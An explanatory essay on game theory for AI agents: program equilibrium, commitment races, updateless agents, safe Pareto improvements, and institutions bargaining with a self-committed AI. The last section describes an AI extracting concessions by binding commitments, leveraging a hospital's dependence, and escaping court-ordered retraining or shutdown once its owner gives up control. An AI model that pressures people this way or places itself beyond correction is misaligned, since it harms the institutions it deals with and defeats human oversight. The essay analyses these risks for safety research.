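If both players submit Match, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, Match defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of solution a program equilibrium in 2004.

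Match is a fixed policy because its text never changes, but it is also adaptive because its move depends on what the opponent submits. Tit-for-tat responds only to moves the opponent has already made, whereas Match responds to the opponent's whole policy before either side has moved. An opponent who studies Match finds nothing to exploit and can do no better than to submit Match as well.

Match is brittle, because a single extra space in one copy makes both programs defect. A program called FairBot, from a 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, instead searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here, S is the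 statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can prove S, and both FairBots cooperate.

FairBot can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own, but no general method can work out what every possible program will do. Lin and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate what an opponent's program will do. The model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and improves it using the resulting payoffs and tests of whether the code runs. This worked in several coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together. Players in these tasks gain by understanding each other, so the results don't show how well a model would spot code written to deceive it.

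### Conditions on secrets

In 2010, Kalai and colleagues extended the idea from programs to any commitment device whose move depends on the other players' devices. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) added devices that can also reveal or withhold a secret.

In their example, a country offers its neighbour a share of a disputed territory without knowing how strong the neighbour's army is. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong neighbour would win with probability 0.7, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.6, while a weak one would win with probability 0.3 and accepts at least 0.2. If the country thinks there is a 20% chance that the neighbour is strong, its average payoff is 0.68 from offering 0.2 and 0.4 from offering 0.6. It therefore offers 0.2, and a strong neighbour goes to war.

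A strong neighbour could avoid the war by letting in inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the country could attack by surprise. A conditional device lets the neighbour admit them only if the country's own device commits the country not to exploit what they find. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could limit it to, including outcomes that waste nothing. They add that current systems don't have these abilities.

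Schlegel and Sun suggest that an AI could forget information on purpose and prove that it had done so, which no human inspector could do. In this case, an AI inspector in a sealed environment could report the army's strength and then delete everything else it had seen. The neighbour would have to be sure that no copy had left the environment.

Devices of this kind make cooperation possible, but they don't determine how much each player gets. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the first player's program cooperates with probability *c* if the second player submits a program that always cooperates with it, and otherwise always defects. The second player gets 3*c* by accepting and at most 1 by refusing, so it accepts when *c* is above one third. The first player then gets 5 − 2*c*, which approaches 4.33 as *c* falls toward one third. That is also the most an extortioner can get in the repeated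 game, but here it takes only one round. The second player could submit the same kind of program, so the larger share goes to whichever player's program the other has to take as given.

### The race to commit

Kokotajlo starts with agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, unless giving in would invite too many further threats. It also makes threats when it expects the other side to give in. When two such agents meet, the one that learns of the other's commitment before making its own gives way. Each therefore has a reason to commit before learning about the other.

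The order in which the agents learn things matters here, not clock time. An AI that works out today what its opponent will commit to next year is already responding to that commitment, much as Brams's omniscient player loses at Chicken by foreseeing the other driver's choice. Thinking about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, so each AI has a reason to commit before thinking very much.

Hasty commitments may be incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but use different theories of fair bargaining to define bullying. For example, suppose A and B have 100 units of a resource to divide, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two players' gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain, so A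 gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands about 67 and B demands 50, which is more than the 100 units available. Each would then punish the other for what its own theory counts as bullying, and their commitments would prevent them from stopping.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes how two AIs can make incompatible commitments without disagreeing about fairness. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Suppose each locks in its demand at a random moment within ten hours, unless it has already verified the other's demand. If verification takes an hour, there is a 19% chance that both lock in. If it takes six minutes, the chance falls to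 2%. But if the AIs also act within one hour instead of ten, the chance is 19% again, so faster verification doesn't help if it makes both AIs commit proportionally faster.

Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. People seldom carry out devastating threats, but he argues that AIs might behave differently because they can bind themselves more easily and credibly than people can, and may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. They could also make these commitments early, before they are wise enough to see the danger.

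### Deciding in advance what to ignore

An updateless agent, such as the program that got only $1 in the number game, acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning anything. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $100. On tails, they pay it $1,000 if they predict that it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads is worth $450 on average. An ordinary agent that sees heads has nothing left to gain and keeps its money, so a good predictor would never pay it on tails. An updateless agent pays, as if it had signed a contract before the toss. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a set of commitments all at once.

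An updateless agent can still learn, but it decides in advance which discoveries will change its behaviour. In Chicken with a crash at −10, it could plan to swerve whenever the other driver has committed to going straight. That avoids a crash, but an opponent who knows the plan will commit, and the agent gets 1. A driver who would otherwise get 1 does better to commit to going straight if more than 85% of opponents would yield. Two agents that each start out believing the figure is 90% will both commit and crash. They may well see the crash coming, but they have already decided not to act on that information.

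Updatelessness therefore leaves a trade-off between learning and committing. Reacting to an opponent helps an agent avoid disaster but also lets the opponent steer it. The agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. It has to rely on its initial beliefs about other agents, and two agents with different beliefs may choose conflicting policies. Greater intelligence may not solve this, since it also makes opponents harder to predict.

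### Yielding most of the time

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes a policy of giving in to unfair demands just rarely enough that the other side would have done better to be fair. This makes exploitation unprofitable without always ending in disaster.

In a game of Chicken where a crash scores −10, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who goes straight and who yields, and each would average 2. A driver who instead commits to going straight does worse than with the coin toss if the other yields less than 12 times out of 13.

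When the opponent has committed anyway, a driver who follows the policy averages only 0.15 because of the occasional crash, while a driver who always yields would get 1. If every opponent exploits a driver who always yields, the policy is better overall as long as it leads at least 46% of them to toss the coin instead.

The policy can deter only opponents who expect it. The post's discussion compares a committed opponent to a boulder in the road. The driver should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for an opponent who became a boulder to make drivers swerve. This distinction makes sense, but an opponent can disguise how its commitment came about.

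An opponent may also have committed to a threat because it expected a different policy. This objection appears in the author's comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda*. Threatening someone who is known to resist may be irrational, but the threat may already be in place by the time anyone knows. Resisting is then as futile as refusing an extortionate program that can no longer change. The policy also relies on a shared idea of what is fair. If A thinks 67 units are fair and B thinks 50 are, each will sometimes refuse an offer that the other considers generous.

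### Softer collisions and trial periods

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that superintelligent AIs, which are far more capable than people, needn't rush to commit. Each can refuse to simulate the other until it has thought carefully and committed. To limit the damage if their demands overlap, each also commits to penalties that grow with the overlap.

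In the post's example, two AIs each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty reduces the other side's share, which increases the penalty that side imposes, until both have 47%. If both claim *d*%, where *d* is more than 50, and adjust the penalties to match, each ends up with (200 − 3*d*)%.

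| Each side's claim | What each side gets | Share of the pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 65% | 5% | 90% |

The scheme works well when the overlap is small, which requires the two sides to have made similar guesses about what is fair. But the AIs in the earlier example, which each demand 60%, would destroy most of what they were bargaining over.

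Within days, the post's author had become much less confident. In a note dated April 13, 2025, the author gave the solution only a 75% chance of working, because an AI might imagine its opponent accurately by accident. On April 16, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An AI could add an exception to its commitment, so that it yields to any opponent that committed before that opponent could know about the exception. Such an opponent can't have been exploiting the exception, so adding it seems to have no downside. But if AIs add it, committing early and in ignorance becomes advantageous again. The author still thinks the graded penalties could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

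Another approach is to make commitments revocable at first. Suppose everyone registers commitments with a shared system, which timestamps each one and makes it binding only after a minute. Until then, the party who made it can withdraw it, and whoever registered later can make their decision to withdraw depend on what the earlier party does. If two drivers throw out their steering wheels a second apart, the slower one can register "I withdraw unless the other driver does", and they don't crash. The system keeps these decisions secret until the time is up, so nobody can make a commitment credible early.

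Drivers would still race to register first, but losing the race would no longer lead to a crash. It would be harder to stop anyone from making a binding commitment outside the system. An AI that expects to win an ordinary commitment race has no reason to use the system unless the other parties refuse to recognise outside commitments.

### Making conflict less costly

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that help both sides without requiring them to agree on what is fair. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the players would otherwise have played the game.

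In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both have armies and both demand the desert, they fight. The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to decide as if conflicting demands would still lead to war. They could do this by tying the representatives' pay to the payoffs the countries would have received with armies.

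| Representatives' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives act on without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference for the countries is that each now gets 1 from a clash instead of −3. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries can accept the change without knowing how often their representatives will clash, since it can't hurt either country.

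Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones, because a country with an army could invade a country without one. This is therefore another use of programs that read each other, and it can be a program equilibrium.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains why two drivers in Chicken may be unable to agree on a simpler deal, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If each expects the other to swerve, each expects to do better without the coin. A driver who is less confident of this has a reason to pretend to be confident.

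They show how payments can help. In their version of Chicken, the second player has an extra move, Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never normally choose it, because swerving is always better. Under the agreement, both players secretly write down Dare or Swerve, then play the moves the agreement prescribes for that combination.

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
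|---|---|---|
| Both Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First Dare, second Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First Swerve, second Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both players write Dare, they crash in 5 cases out of 12 and swerve in the others. Otherwise, the second player concedes and the first pays them part of the 8. Every payoff under the agreement is half the original plus 2.5, so Dare and Swerve compare as they did before, and each player should write down what they would have played without the agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found that payments made safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games.

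A program can also keep its original demand and add a clause for renegotiation, as in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). If two such programs would otherwise conflict, each proposes outcomes that are better for both, and they settle on one that both have proposed. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player has an incentive to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. These would make it less important to read code in advance, but a player would need to have something to lose by breaking its word.

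These proposals make the contest over who gets more much less destructive, but they don't end it. Their main weakness is that players may demand more when conflict does less damage. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda* expects an AI to join such an agreement only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to raise its demands, and says it is still unclear exactly what that requires. It also warns that developers could rule out these agreements by accident. For instance, a rule that an AI must never change its goals without human approval could prevent a useful change when no human is available to approve it.

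For now this work is mostly theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that participants in a February workshop on what AI companies could do stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests that catch unambiguously bad behaviour in models. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. That criticism seems fair for the replies to Kokotajlo. Each would prevent some collisions, but only if the AIs adopt the right rule before making a worse commitment.

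### People facing an AI that has bound itself

Suppose an AI and a public institution can produce something worth 10 if they agree on how to divide it, and nothing if they don't. If neither can commit, they might settle on 5 each. If the AI can prove that it will accept no less than 8, the institution has to choose between 2 and nothing. If the institution only wants the most it can get, it takes the 2, so the AI's power to bind itself shifts 3 from the institution to the AI.

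If the institution refuses with probability *r*, the AI averages 8(1 − *r*), which is less than 5 when *r* exceeds 37.5%. An institution can credibly adopt such a policy because it can bind itself even if its members can't. A legislature can forbid officials to accept certain terms, as Congress does for Schelling's trade delegation, and it can do so before any AI has made a demand.

An institution also deals with many AIs, so refusing one can deter others. If it refuses every demand for 8, it gets 5 from each AI it deters and nothing from the rest. Accepting every demand would get it 2 each time, so refusing is better if it deters more than 40% of the AIs. Someone who meets such an AI only once, as a customer or job applicant, doesn't gain from deterring the next demand. Ordinary resentment may not protect them either, because people gave in to an extortionate program more readily when they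 had plenty of time and knew it was a program.

Refusal is harder if the institution already depends on the AI. If a hospital would lose 5 by going without the system that runs its wards, it must choose between gaining 2 and losing 5, and the AI could demand more than 8. The hospital needs a replacement ready before the negotiation starts. Refusal also can't deter an AI that committed before the institution announced its policy, although it may still deter AIs that commit later.

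Commitment gives an AI power over people only while it still needs their agreement. In the discussion of the 2025 post on commitment races, one commenter points out that a superintelligence able to take whatever it wants has no reason to bargain with people for a share.

People may also be able to undo the commitment. Schelling's house seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from his bet. Similarly, a court could order a company to retrain its AI or switch it off, which would end the AI's commitment to its final offer. This works against an owner who uses an AI to make demands the owner couldn't credibly make in person, as long as the court has power over the owner and the owner still controls the system. If the owner has given up control to make the commitment believable, the court needs another way to stop the system.
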